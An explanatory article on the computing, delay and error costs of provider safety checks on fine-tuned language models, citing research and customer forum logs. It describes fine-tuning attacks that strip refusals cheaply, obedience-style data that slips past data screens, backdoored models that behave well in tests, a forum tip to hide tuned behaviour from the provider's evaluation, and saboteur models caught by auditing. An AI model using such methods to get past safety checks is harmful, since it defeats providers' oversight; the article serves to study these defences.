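# The costs of safety checks on fine-tuned models for providers and customers

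## What is a safety check on a fine-tuned model, and why do providers run one?

A safety check on a fine-tuned model is a test that an AI company runs on a language model after a customer has customized it and before anyone can use it. If the model gives too many harmful answers, the company refuses to serve it. OpenAI and Microsoft both publish outlines of their checks. The checks are meant to keep dangerous models out of service, but they use computing time, make customers wait, and occasionally lose the company the business of a customer who did nothing wrong.

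### Fine-tuning on the provider's machines

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, to fit it to a task. Each example pairs an input with the answer the customer wants. In Microsoft's example of a support agent for its Xbox console, the standing instruction is to be friendly and concise and to talk only about Xbox, the user asks whether Xbox is better than PlayStation, and the reply politely declines to take sides. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that answers like those in the examples become more likely. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, requires at least ten examples and recommends starting with fifty.

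Customers fine-tune models for mostly ordinary reasons. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists consistent formatting, shorter and therefore cheaper prompts, the use of private data, and the ability to use a small model for a narrow task that would otherwise need a large one. Microsoft's *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements* (AliciaFrame, 2024) gives the example of NI, a test equipment maker that tuned GPT-4 to write code in NI's own graphical programming language. NI's chief software engineer reported that the tuned model did at least twice as well on the company's internal metrics as the best alternatives it had tried.

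Anyone who has downloaded an open model can fine-tune it at home without going through a company. Hosted fine-tuning, however, takes place on the provider's machines, and the provider also serves the resulting model. In the arrangement that Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, the customer uploads a file, the provider trains the model in its own private environment, and the customer receives an address for sending questions to the model, but never its weights. One such run, from the uploaded file to a finished or failed model, is called a tuning job. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, and even existing customers can't start new jobs after January 6, 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page.

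Because the provider holds the model throughout, it can test the model and withhold it. It also has reason to. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) argues that a provider that trains the model and delivers its answers is directly responsible for them and could be legally liable for harmful ones.

### How tuning undoes refusals

Companies train their chat models to refuse requests for things like malware or bomb-making instructions. In October 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that ten examples could undo that training in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each example paired a harmful request with a compliant answer, and fine-tuning on them through OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20. The resulting model complied with nearly any harmful instruction, including kinds the examples didn't cover. To measure the change, the researchers used 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, taken from OpenAI's and Meta's lists of prohibited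 uses, and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5.

A second set of ten examples contained nothing toxic. It trained the model to put obedience to the user first, which was enough to make the model comply with almost any harmful request. A provider that only reads the training file will therefore miss some attacks. The researchers then tuned models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary questions and answers that developers use to make models more helpful. This also weakened the models' refusals, though less. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget some of its safety training as it learns something new, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness.

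A later paper, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examined what happens inside the model. The researchers tuned two small open models on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. The share of harmful test requests that drew an unsafe answer rose from 6 to 75 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7 to 64 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A signal for refusal still built up through the layers of the tuned models, but a stronger signal for compliance overrode it close to the output. Copying the final layer's activity from a safety-trained model into its tuned version restored 97 percent of the lost margin in favor of refusal. Retraining on ten safety examples reduced the rate of unsafe answers to zero.

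The effect depends heavily on the tuning method. Those figures come from full tuning, which changes all of a model's weights. With LoRA, a lighter method that can make only a small part of the changes full tuning can, 100 examples made neither model less safe. After 5,000 examples, the Llama model gave unsafe answers to 45 percent of the requests and the Qwen model to 9 percent. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA tuning on school mathematics problems also weakened refusals substantially, though less than harmful data did. All of these are small open models, and Guo and colleagues do not settle whether the largest ones are as fragile. Still, a customer with harmless training data can plausibly end up with an unsafe model, and neither the customer nor the provider will know until somebody tests it.

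The companies' own explanations fit this research. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to tuning in 2023, it said its screening was meant to preserve the default model's safety features. AliciaFrame, writing for Microsoft, said that customers worried about removing the built-in safeguards by accident and that the company wanted to stop bad actors from removing them on purpose.

### One job through the release gate

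The release gate is the rule that a provider deploys a fine-tuned model only after it passes the provider's safety checks. A log that a customer posted on OpenAI's forum in February 2026, under the title *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, records one job almost to the end.

The customer had uploaded a file of examples for GPT-4.1 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. OpenAI's system created the job at 15:31:07, validated the files in seven seconds, and started training three seconds later. Training ended at 16:18:34, and in the same second the log records a new fine-tuned model and the start of an evaluation against OpenAI's usage policies. The evaluation never finished because one of its tests, refusals_v3, hit an internal error that two retries did not fix. The job ended as failed, and the customer had a complete model with no verdict on whether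 it met the policies.

Before training, the provider checks the customer's training file in a step called the data screen, which has no separate entry in the log. At the 2023 launch, OpenAI ran each file through the moderation endpoint, a public service that labels text as harmful or not, and a second system based on GPT-4. A customer whose file fails gets a short notice. One customer copied theirs into *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*. It gives two possible grounds, that the file "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or that it tries to produce a model whose outputs would violate them, but does not identify the examples.

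Microsoft's data screen looks for four types of harm: violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, if the screen finds content above a set severity, the job fails before training begins and the customer receives a message listing the types of harm found.

A file that passes goes on to training, and the finished model then goes through the model check, which tests its answers. OpenAI tests in 13 categories. Three cover hate, hate with threats, and threatening harassment. Two cover self-harm, one for instructions and one for expressions of intent. Two cover sexual content, one of them specifically for content involving minors. The others are violence, illicit acts, propaganda, sensitive data, highly sensitive data, and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies. Some of the definitions are concrete. For example,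 an answer on how to shoplift counts as illicit. Others are circular, and a customer learns very little from reading that "advice" means advice "that violates our policies."

OpenAI sets a separate threshold for each category and blocks a model if its share of failed test answers in any category is above that threshold. For example, if the check asked 200 questions about violence and the threshold were 5 percent (both numbers are invented), an eleventh bad answer would block the model, however well it did in the other twelve categories. OpenAI's guide doesn't give the real thresholds. A threshold of zero would be hard to apply, since the Llama model in Guo and colleagues' experiment gave unsafe answers to 6 percent of the test requests before any tuning. When a model fails, OpenAI names the failed categories in a message attached to the job, and the customer can revise the data and try again.

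Microsoft checks the tuned model for the same four types of harm as in its data screen. It simulates conversations with the model, much as it does when it tests its base models, and blocks the model if the rate of harmful answers is above an acceptable level. The check probably works much like the evaluation tool that Microsoft offers customers for their own applications. Microsoft explains that in this tool, one GPT-4o model generates hostile conversations and another labels the answers on a scale from very low to high risk.

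Customers cannot change Microsoft's thresholds, which stay the same even for customers who have set up their own content filters (separate software that screens a model's inputs and outputs once it is in use). Microsoft runs the evaluation in a private workspace in the customer's region and keeps only the verdict, deployable or not deployable. This helps protect confidentiality, but it presumably leaves little to review if the customer later disputes the result.

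Microsoft's page lists GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which date from 2023 and 2024. The procedure matches the one AliciaFrame announced in May 2024. Microsoft's current customers can still tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*).

Scrutiny continues after a model passes the safety check. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) also describes continuous automated tests of tuned models and monitoring of how customers use them.

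### Wrongful rejections, rightful ones, and wrongful releases

A safety check can make two kinds of error. It can block a dataset or model that the provider should have allowed, which is a wrongful rejection, or it can let through a tuned model that the provider should have blocked but then serves, which is a wrongful release. Customers complain about three different kinds of rejection, one of which is not wrongful.

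Some rejections are errors under the provider's own rule. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a GPT-4.1 mini model tuned on questions about data analysis had failed OpenAI's check. The customer then retrained on an older dataset that had produced a passing model, using the same random seed and settings, and the new model failed too. Someone replied in the thread that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence. The February 2026 failure was also an error of this kind, at least if the model would have passed a working test. Other customers reported the same internal error with unrelated datasets, and later in the year a customer reported in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* that it had occurred three times on two further models.

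Errors of this kind can also occur without an outage, because automated checks rely on another model to judge the answers, and that model can be wrong. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) includes examples of tuned models that produced incoherent text, on which the safety verdicts were unreliable. The judging model may label a garbled answer harmful when it is merely useless, or safe because it detects nothing harmful in it.

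In other cases the check works as intended, but its rule is so broad that it blocks a legitimate project. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, wrote to Microsoft's help forum about a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. Microsoft's data screen had rejected the training file for violence, apparently flagging 70 lines. Ayala's organization could not remove those lines because it needed them to train the classifier. It already had Microsoft's approval to modify the content filters on its deployed models, but that approval did not cover the data screen. If Ayala's account of the purpose is right, the screen had no good reason to stop the project.

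An honest customer's model can also become unsafe. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that tunes a model into a tutor for high school students and trusts the original safety training to survive. If it doesn't, the tutor may produce harmful material far outside its lessons. A provider that blocks this model has made no mistake, even though the customer meant no harm and the training file contained nothing harmful. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) similarly requires that its detector leave legitimate users undisturbed, except those whose tuning turns out harmful by accident. A rejection is therefore wrongful only if the provider misapplies its own rule or the rule is too broad.

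Customers can't easily see the difference between harmless training data and a harmless model. They may be right that their data was harmless even if the model trained on it is not. A forum complaint about a failed model check is therefore weak evidence of a wrongful rejection unless something else supports it, such as an error message or an identical job that passed earlier. Forum posts also come only from customers who chose to write, so they can show that a certain kind of rejection happens but not how often. In at least one case, *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, a poster who writes as a member of OpenAI's staff acknowledges the problem, apologizing to developers and wishing for "better precision around which datasets were harmful vs not."

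Wrongful releases are even harder to detect, since a customer who has gotten a dangerous model past the check has no reason to post about it. Qi and colleagues' obedience examples show how an attacker might get past a data screen. The model check is harder to fool, but they warn that a model with a backdoor can behave well in every test and misbehave only when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. Honest customers sometimes use a milder form of this technique. One reply to the February 2026 log recommends training with a very specific standing instruction, so that the tuned behavior doesn't appear when OpenAI runs its tests. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by Qi and colleagues, concluded that no existing safeguard was guaranteed to prevent harmful customization.

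The costs of a release gate fall under five headings:

- computing, for the test questions and the grading of the answers
- delay between the end of training and the first day of use
- lost customers, when honest ones meet a rejection and leave or give up
- disputes, meaning the time that customers and support staff spend on rejections nobody has explained
- harm from models that the provider wrongly releases

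## How much computing does a safety check add to a tuning job?

A model check uses computing twice, for the tuned model's answers and for a second model's grading of them. One check therefore costs:

prompts × repeats × checkpoints × (price of an answer + price of grading it)

Repeats are the number of times the provider runs each prompt, since the model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Checkpoints are copies of the model saved at different points in training. OpenAI keeps one from the end of each of the last three passes through the training file, and customers can use any of them. If a provider tests only the final model, the earlier copies go unchecked, but testing all three triples the computing required.

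### A worked example

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its test, so the quantities here are assumptions:

- 200 prompts in each of OpenAI's 13 categories, or 2,600 in all
- one answer to each prompt, from the final model only
- 600 tokens read and 300 written for each answer
- 800 tokens read and 100 written for each grading, since the grader has to read the prompt, the answer and its own instructions

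The prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, its current price list. A tuned GPT-4.1 costs $3 per million tokens read and $12 per million written, which makes 0.54 cents an answer. If the grader is GPT-6.1 Sol, one of OpenAI's newer models, it costs $2 and $10 per million, or 0.26 cents a grading. Together that is 0.8 cents, and 2,600 graded answers cost $20.80. A smaller tuned model or a cheaper grader lowers the total:

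| Tuned model | Grader | Answers | Grading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-6.1 Sol | $14.04 | $6.76 | $20.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-6 Luna | $14.04 | $0.34 | $14.38 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-6.1 Sol | $3.74 | $6.76 | $10.50 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-6 Luna | $3.74 | $0.34 | $4.08 |

These are customer prices, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. OpenAI also lists half-price rates for all four models, which would halve every total. But a grader that reasons at length before giving a verdict would produce far more than 100 tokens, which would raise the cost.

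Other published figures suggest that the example is about the right size. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project that collects test results, estimates that a grading model adds 60 percent to the tokens a test uses. The example adds 100 percent, which is on the high side. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), an experiment on how models make decisions, made 16,564 calls to eight mostly small models for $5.35, or about 0.03 cents a call. The cheapest row in the table comes to 0.08 cents a call. The experiment's follow-up runs cost about $45, partly because they used more expensive models and partly because they had to repeat calls that returned answers in the wrong format.

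One customer's bill suggests a much higher price for grading. *Agent playground billing with an outrageous unexpected charge* (noirot, 2025), a September post on Microsoft's help forum, describes a 10-euro charge for safety evaluation after a short session with three test agents. By noirot's estimate, Microsoft charged about 20 euros per million tokens evaluated, more than six times the model's own price. At that rate, reading the prompts and answers in the example would cost about 42 euros. A Microsoft moderator replied that customers can switch the feature off, but didn't comment on the rate. The charge was for an optional service, so it shows little about what Microsoft's release gate costs Microsoft.

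The formula for Microsoft's gate probably also needs a term for the model that plays the hostile user. If the simulated conversation runs to several turns, the answers also take more computing, because the tuned model has to process the earlier turns again each time.

### Why precision is expensive

A safety check estimates a model's true failure rate from a sample of answers. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true failure rate and n is the number of independent answers. For a model that fails 2 percent of the time in some category, 200 prompts give a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 200) = 0.0099, or about one percentage point, which is half the failure rate. Such a test produces four failures on average, but about one test in twenty will produce eight or more, for an estimated rate of 4 percent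 or higher.

Because n is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many prompts. With 800 prompts in each category, the check in the first row of the table costs $83.20. Reducing the error to a tenth of a percentage point would take 19,600 prompts in each category and cost about $2,040.

A provider doesn't need that precision for every model. A model that complies with nearly every prompt fails after a few dozen, and one that refuses all 200 is unlikely to have a compliance rate much above a threshold of 5 percent. Starting with a small test and adding prompts only when the result is close to the pass threshold would use less computing.

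Repeating each prompt can reveal failures that a single try misses. Broadwater (2026) reports in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* that most safety benchmarks ask each question only one to three times. Broadwater instead put the same prompts to several models many times, and found that models with similar scores after a few tries sometimes had substantially different failure rates after many. If a prompt draws a harmful answer 2 percent of the time, a single try will probably miss the problem, but 50 tries have a 64 percent chance of catching it. Running 50 tries would raise the cost of the example check from $20.80 to $1,040.

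Repeating each prompt 50 times would give a less precise estimate of the category's failure rate than using 50 times as many different prompts, because a model's answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. Broadwater treats repeats as independent trials and warns that the error estimates may be too small if the repeats aren't independent.

The figures so far assume short questions and short answers. A customer may instead want a model that completes long tasks on a computer by clicking and typing, which is far more expensive to test realistically. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) estimates that one run of OSWorld, a test with more than 300 such tasks, costs up to thousands of dollars per model, and suggests this is one reason OSWorld's creators settled for a single run. Even at $1,000 for 300 tasks, each task costs over $3, about 400 times as much as a graded answer in the example.

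### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is an AI system that investigates a tuned model, choosing each step based on what it has found so far. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* tested one built on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model. The agent could read individual examples from the training file, get a summary of the whole file, put the same question to the tuned model and the original, and run code. It could also run Qi and colleagues' benchmark of 330 harmful requests, as written or adapted to what it had found in the training file. At the end, it gave the tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

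The researchers audited eight maliciously tuned models and five harmless ones, 20 times each with every combination of tools. They set the cutoff score so that 1 percent of the audits of harmless models raised a false alarm. With all its tools, the agent detected malicious tuning in 56.2 percent of its audits of the maliciously tuned models.

The 1 percent false-alarm rate is uncertain because it rests on a single false alarm in 100 audits (five harmless models, each audited 20 times). When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the same agent's detection rate fell to 6.2 percent. Even if the true rate is 1 percent, false alarms would accumulate for a provider whose customers are nearly all honest.

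The study's best-known cost figure, about $1 per audit, is for a weaker version of the agent that could only read training examples and question the models. Each audit took about 24 turns over several minutes and cost less than 1 percent of the $120 that the researchers paid OpenAI for an average tuning job. This version detected 20.3 percent of malicious tuning at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The version that detected 56.2 percent cost more, but the researchers don't say how much. At the prices in the worked example, one run of the 330-prompt benchmark on a tuned GPT-4.1 would cost $2.64, more than the weaker agent's entire audit.

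The researchers also ran ten simple audits and gave the transcripts to a final auditor, which could investigate further before giving its own score. This detected 49.4 percent of malicious tuning with no false alarms, against 5.6 percent for a single simple audit. It must have cost more than $10. On this small set of models, running several audits looks like a better use of money than adding tools. One combination of four tools detected only 4.2 percent at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, because an agent with more tools also finds small weaknesses in harmless models and raises their scores.

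Other audits need less grading but more answers. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for biased content that somebody has planted in the training data so that it appears in one kind of task. It first compares how the original and tuned models would continue 4,229 prompts from 141 tasks. It then samples full responses from both models on the three tasks where they differ most and looks for phrases that recur only in the tuned model's responses. This uses simple text statistics instead of a grading model. But the provider has to run two models instead of one, and Sun and colleagues note that a longer shortlist of tasks takes more computing and might raise more false alarms.

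### Small jobs and large ones

The cost of a model check hardly depends on how much the customer paid for training. The same check can therefore be trivial for one job and cost more than the training for another:

| Check | $5 job | $120 job | $500 job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple audit, $1 | 20% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Ten audits and a final one, at least $10 | 200% | 8% | 2% |
| 2,600 graded answers from GPT-4.1, $20.80 | 416% | 17% | 4% |

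A $5 job is not unusually small. OpenAI charges $25 per million tokens to train GPT-4.1, so $5 pays for about 130 examples of 500 tokens each, with three passes through the file. OpenAI advises customers to start with 50 examples. If a job fails the check and the customer revises the data and tries again, the full check has to be run again. Customers presumably repeat small experimental jobs the most.

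The provider can't solve this by exempting small jobs, because an attack can be a small job. The ten-example attack that Qi and colleagues ran in 2023 cost less than $0.20, so even the $1 audit would have cost more than five times as much as the training.

The data screen is easier to justify on a small job because its cost grows with the size of the training file. Processing a million input tokens with GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2, while training GPT-4.1 on them costs $25 per pass.

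### People, test sets and engineering

Some of the cost of a check is human labor. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates what OpenAI spent on GDPval, a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations. The estimated total is $566,296, or about $430 a task, based on 30 tasks per occupation, five reviews per task, 109 minutes per review and the average wage in each occupation. The paper describes this as a low-to-medium-confidence estimate and a likely lower bound. The paper's own question set, with at least 50 machine-written questions for each of 43 occupations, cost less than $1,000, or under 50 cents a question.

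A safety prompt is much shorter than a GDPval task, so it should cost much less than $430. The wages behind that estimate average about $47 an hour. At that rate, if a person needed half an hour to write and check each prompt, a set of 2,600 would cost about $61,000. That is about $6 a job for a provider with 10,000 tuning jobs and $61 a job for one with 1,000.

The provider also has to update the set as its policies change and as customers learn what the test contains. The test that failed in the February 2026 log was named refusals_v3, which suggests that OpenAI had already revised it at least twice. Someone also has to keep the system running, and one full-time engineer would cost about $94,000 a year at the same average wage, and probably much more in practice.

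Human review is expensive unless the provider reviews only a small share of jobs. Fifteen minutes of a reviewer's time costs about $12 at $47 an hour. If the provider sends one job in a hundred to a reviewer, the average cost is about 12 cents a job.

More human time may also make an audit more reliable. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a person worked with an auditing agent to examine models before release. They identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, the experiment covered only five models, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. An audit that took a person one working day would cost about $380 in wages alone, more than three times the price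 of the average job in the auditing-agent study. A company can afford that for its own new models, but can hardly afford it for every model its customers tune.

### Do falling prices make the checks cheaper?

Computing is getting cheaper fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of work at the research group Epoch AI, estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The fall is steepest soon after a model first reaches the score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, so the estimate may not hold for judging whether answers are harmful. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to as much as a thousandfold for some levels of performance.

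A safety check benefits less from this than the headline rate suggests. The provider can switch to a cheaper grader, but the tuned model has to produce the answers itself. In the first row of the worked example, making the grader 13 times cheaper lowers the bill only from $20.80 to $14.56. The rest of the saving comes when customers tune newer, cheaper models. Those models will probably also cost less to train, so the check would remain about the same share of the job's cost.

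More thorough tests could easily use up the remaining savings. If the whole check became 13 times cheaper and the provider spent the same $20.80 on extra prompts, the standard error would shrink from one percentage point to 0.27. Ten repeats on all three checkpoints would multiply the bill by 30, more than cancelling the saving. A better grader could do the same, since grading 2,600 answers would cost $33.80 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 34 cents with GPT-6 Luna. A provider that always used its strongest model might save nothing. The price of a reviewer's time doesn't fall with the price of tokens, so human review is likely to make up a growing share of the cost of a check.

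## How long does a safety check delay a model?

A customer can't use a fine-tuned model until the safety check ends. On OpenAI's service, the check probably takes less than 15 minutes when it works properly. If it malfunctions, the customer can lose the finished model and be delayed by a day or more.

### Two broken checks, minute by minute

The February 2026 job, which left a customer with a complete GPT-4.1 mini model and no verdict, spent almost as long in the check as in training. In May, a customer with the same problem posted a second log in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*. The gaps between log entries give these times:

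| Stage | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| File validation | 7 s | under 1 s |
| Training | 47 min 17 s | 45 min 19 s |
| First attempt at the check | 11 min 3 s | under 1 s |
| Second attempt | 30 min 1 s | 10 min 11 s |
| Third attempt | no end time | no end time |

The February check ran for at least 41 minutes. Its second attempt lasted almost exactly half an hour, probably because the test hung until it reached a time limit. The May times are less reliable because that log records a checkpoint from halfway through training only two seconds after the start.

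Neither log contains a finding against the model. The February customer's data was probably not at fault, since unrelated datasets had also failed and someone in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* wrote that the problem had started within the last 24 hours. According to the May customer, the February thread closed after someone noticed that the test was running again, and OpenAI never posted a cause. The May customer also asked whether the finished model was usable, but OpenAI's list of forum threads, which runs to mid-July, shows no replies.

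Customers did get an answer about an earlier breakdown, in October 2025. In *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, they reported that refusals_v3 was failing on GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, with errors in categories such as hate and illicit acts, though one of them had had no trouble the week before. A forum member called VeitB replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update and that new jobs should work, but that customers might have to wait "a day or two" before retrying a rejected one. When a customer asked for a release note, VeitB had nothing to add. Another customer then wrote that new jobs still hung for a long time and failed with the same error. Someone apparently on OpenAI's staff asked for the job's ID so that the company could investigate.

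*Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, the thread about a dataset that had passed before, contains the same advice to wait. Together, the threads show that the test broke down at least three times between October 2025 and May 2026, but they can't show what share of jobs the breakdowns affected.

### How long a working check takes

OpenAI's guide gives no typical time for the safety check, and customers have little reason to post logs of jobs that went well. The check is part of the fine-tuning job, so it can't take longer than a successful job does. OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company tests all fine-tuned models. A customer in *Fine-tune snapshots still missing sampling permissions after finishing training* quoted the log message that follows a pass: "Usage policy evaluations completed, model is now enabled for sampling."

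The sample job in OpenAI's guide, from May 2025, took 15 minutes and 16 seconds from creation to finish. The University of Cambridge's tutorial *Finetuning an OpenAI model* documents a January 2025 job that took 14 minutes and 54 seconds. In *OpenAI finetuning continuously failing*, a customer tuning GPT-4.1 mini wrote that small jobs usually finished in under 15 minutes. The February job used the same model, and its second attempt at the check alone took twice as long. If OpenAI asks every model the same questions, a working check should take no longer after a large job than after a small one.

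The check may well account for much of those 15 minutes. The Cambridge job trained on 27,245 tokens, 16 times as many as OpenAI's sample job, but finished slightly sooner. The jobs used different small models, but the comparison suggests that most of the time went to fixed steps, such as setting up the machines and running the check.

Microsoft's delay is harder to establish. The *Azure OpenAI GPT-4o-mini fine-tuning tutorial (classic)* includes a log in which the job is marked as succeeded eleven and a half minutes after the last training step. A safety check could have run in that time, but the log has no entry for one. The log also dates from May 2024, two months before the date in the name of the model it supposedly describes, so it probably comes from an older model, which Microsoft may not have checked at all.

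In principle, a check takes only a few minutes, because the provider can ask many questions at once. The Cambridge tutorial collected 125 one-sentence answers from its tuned model in under six seconds and graded them in under four. At that pace, the 2,600 graded answers in the earlier cost example would take a little over three minutes, though longer answers would take more time. The tutorial estimates that grading 125 answers one at a time would take two or three minutes, so grading 2,600 would take between 40 minutes and an hour. Grading many answers at once uses the same number of tokens, so a provider with spare machines can shorten the wait without paying for more computing.

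The data screen usually adds little delay. According to the Cambridge tutorial, OpenAI checks a file's content while the job's status is "validating files," the stage that took seven seconds in February. The May file got through in under a second, which seems too fast for a model to have read it, so OpenAI may do some of the screening at another point. Validation can also get stuck. A customer in *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?* had been trying to tune a model for a week without getting past this stage, but the post doesn't show whether the data screen was responsible.

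### Delays with other causes

Many of the longest waits customers describe come before training, when a validated job sits in a queue. In September 2025, customers in *Fine-tuning job* (2025) reported waits of 22 to about 40 hours, and OpenAI (2025) said on its status page that high load was the cause. One customer in *Finetuning waiting indefinitely* had GPT-4o jobs finish within 15 minutes one week, but a job the next week waited almost 24 hours.

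The queues returned in 2026, causing delays that had nothing to do with safety. A customer in *Fine-tuning job never moves out of queued state* reported jobs that took 10 to 11 hours instead of the usual two to four. In April, a reply in *Is the fine tuning servers down again?* confirmed that some jobs could take up to 24 hours because of the number of jobs waiting. In June, *Gpt-4.1-mini fine-tuning jobs stuck in queued ~24h, never reaching running* (2026) described a customer who canceled one job after 19 hours, submitted another, and was still waiting 24 hours later.

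Training can also fail, with a message much like the one from a broken check. In *Fine-tuning jobs failing with "internal error"*, a customer's job failed three times, each after about 18 minutes of training. The customer saw "internal error," just as in February, but the log has no finished model or evaluation. A later reply included an apology and news of a fix.

One incident could belong in either group. On September 11, 2025, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning jobs experiencing delays* (2025) reported a problem in the "finalizing step" of new jobs, and full recovery came about seven hours after the company identified it. The model check comes near the end of a job, so it may be part of that step, but the notice doesn't mention the check.

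### How the delay multiplies

OpenAI's guide advises customers to keep iterating, and a team often needs the results of one version before it can plan the next. A team that tunes ten versions one after another and keeps only one still waits for ten checks. It can't try out a version until it passes, because OpenAI makes checkpoints available only after the job succeeds.

A rejection costs more than a wait. The team has to find the problem in its data, repair it, train again, and sit through another check. The total delay that the model check causes is:

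n × c + r × (d + t + c)

Here n is the number of versions, c the length of a check, r the number of rejections, d the time needed to repair the data, and t the training time.

Suppose that training takes 47 minutes, as in February. Suppose also that a check takes 10 minutes, a repair takes three hours, and two of the ten versions fail once before they pass (these three numbers are assumptions). The project then takes more than 17 hours:

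| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Training ten versions | 7 h 50 min |
| Checking ten versions | 1 h 40 min |
| Repairing the data twice | 6 h |
| Retraining and rechecking twice | 1 h 54 min |
| Total | 17 h 24 min |

The check more than doubles the length of the project, but the team spends only two of the extra nine and a half hours waiting for tests to run. Nearly all the rest goes to repairs and retraining. With these numbers, rejections cause more delay than routine waiting if more than about 4 percent of versions fail, but the real failure rate is unknown.

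A broken test would cause a longer delay than either. If one check failed as it did in February and the team waited a day before retrying, the team would lose 41 minutes on the failed check, 24 hours on the wait, and 57 minutes on retraining and rechecking. This delay of more than 25 hours for one version would be longer than the whole project in the table.

Queues also lengthen the delay from each rejection, because a corrected job has to queue again. If the queue were ten hours long, the two rejections in the example would add another 20 hours, even though the check doesn't cause the queue itself.

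A team can avoid some of the waiting by tuning several versions at once, if the provider has the capacity. If ten 10-minute checks ran at the same time, the team would wait 10 minutes instead of 100. This only works for versions the team can plan in advance, and if they share a flawed dataset, all ten may fail.

### Ways to shorten the wait

The safest improvement would be to keep the finished model when a test breaks down and rerun only the test. In February, this would have spared the customer another 47 minutes of training. Rerunning only the test adds no safety risk, since the model stays blocked until it passes.

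A provider could also test checkpoints while training continues. The February job made two passes through its data, so a test of the first checkpoint could have started about 24 minutes before training ended. If the model was already failing badly, the customer could have stopped the job and begun repairs. The provider would still have to test the final model even if the checkpoint passed, because further training can weaken a model's refusals, as Guo and colleagues' LoRA experiments suggest. Early tests would therefore save time only on jobs that fail, but they would add to the computing bill for every job.

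Safety-checking only the version the customer chooses would cut the ten checks in the example to one. But to choose well, the customer needs to know how the unchecked versions answer new questions. In the Cambridge job, the last two checkpoints both scored 94 percent on the facts they had trained on, but 62 and 66 percent on new cases. Giving customers unrestricted access to unchecked models would bypass the release gate. A provider could instead run the customer's test questions itself and return only the scores. It would also have to block use of the other checkpoints, or a customer could submit a safe one for the check and then use an unsafe one.

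A limited release would let the customer use the model while the tests finish, perhaps with a cap on the number of requests and a filter on the answers. Honest customers could start measuring quality at once. But a cap does little to stop an attacker, who may need only one set of instructions from a model that no longer refuses. The customer also gains little when the check takes 10 minutes. Limited release would save the most time during an outage, but the provider would be serving models it could not test, and an attacker who followed the forum would know when to submit a job. Restricting limited release to customers with a long record of harmless jobs would reduce that risk, but even these customers can make a model unsafe by accident.

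## Why do harmless datasets and models fail the checks?

Some customers report that their models failed safety checks even though the training data had nothing to do with violence, sex, crime or anything else the checks cover. One had tuned a model to plan data analyses. Another, who posted *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, had taught a model a small programming language. OpenAI flagged that job for harassment, though the customer says the data didn't contain "a single negative word."

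Some of these models may really have become less safe. Others may have failed by chance, because the check has many parts and each measurement is noisy. Others may have failed because the provider's test had changed or stopped working.

### Narrow training and lost refusals

A training file for a narrow task often contains only one kind of answer. The data-analysis customer's file paired questions about data with lists of steps. If such a file contains no refusals, the model may learn to answer everything with a plan, including a question about how to steal credit card numbers. The model check would count that plan as a failure because the model should have refused.

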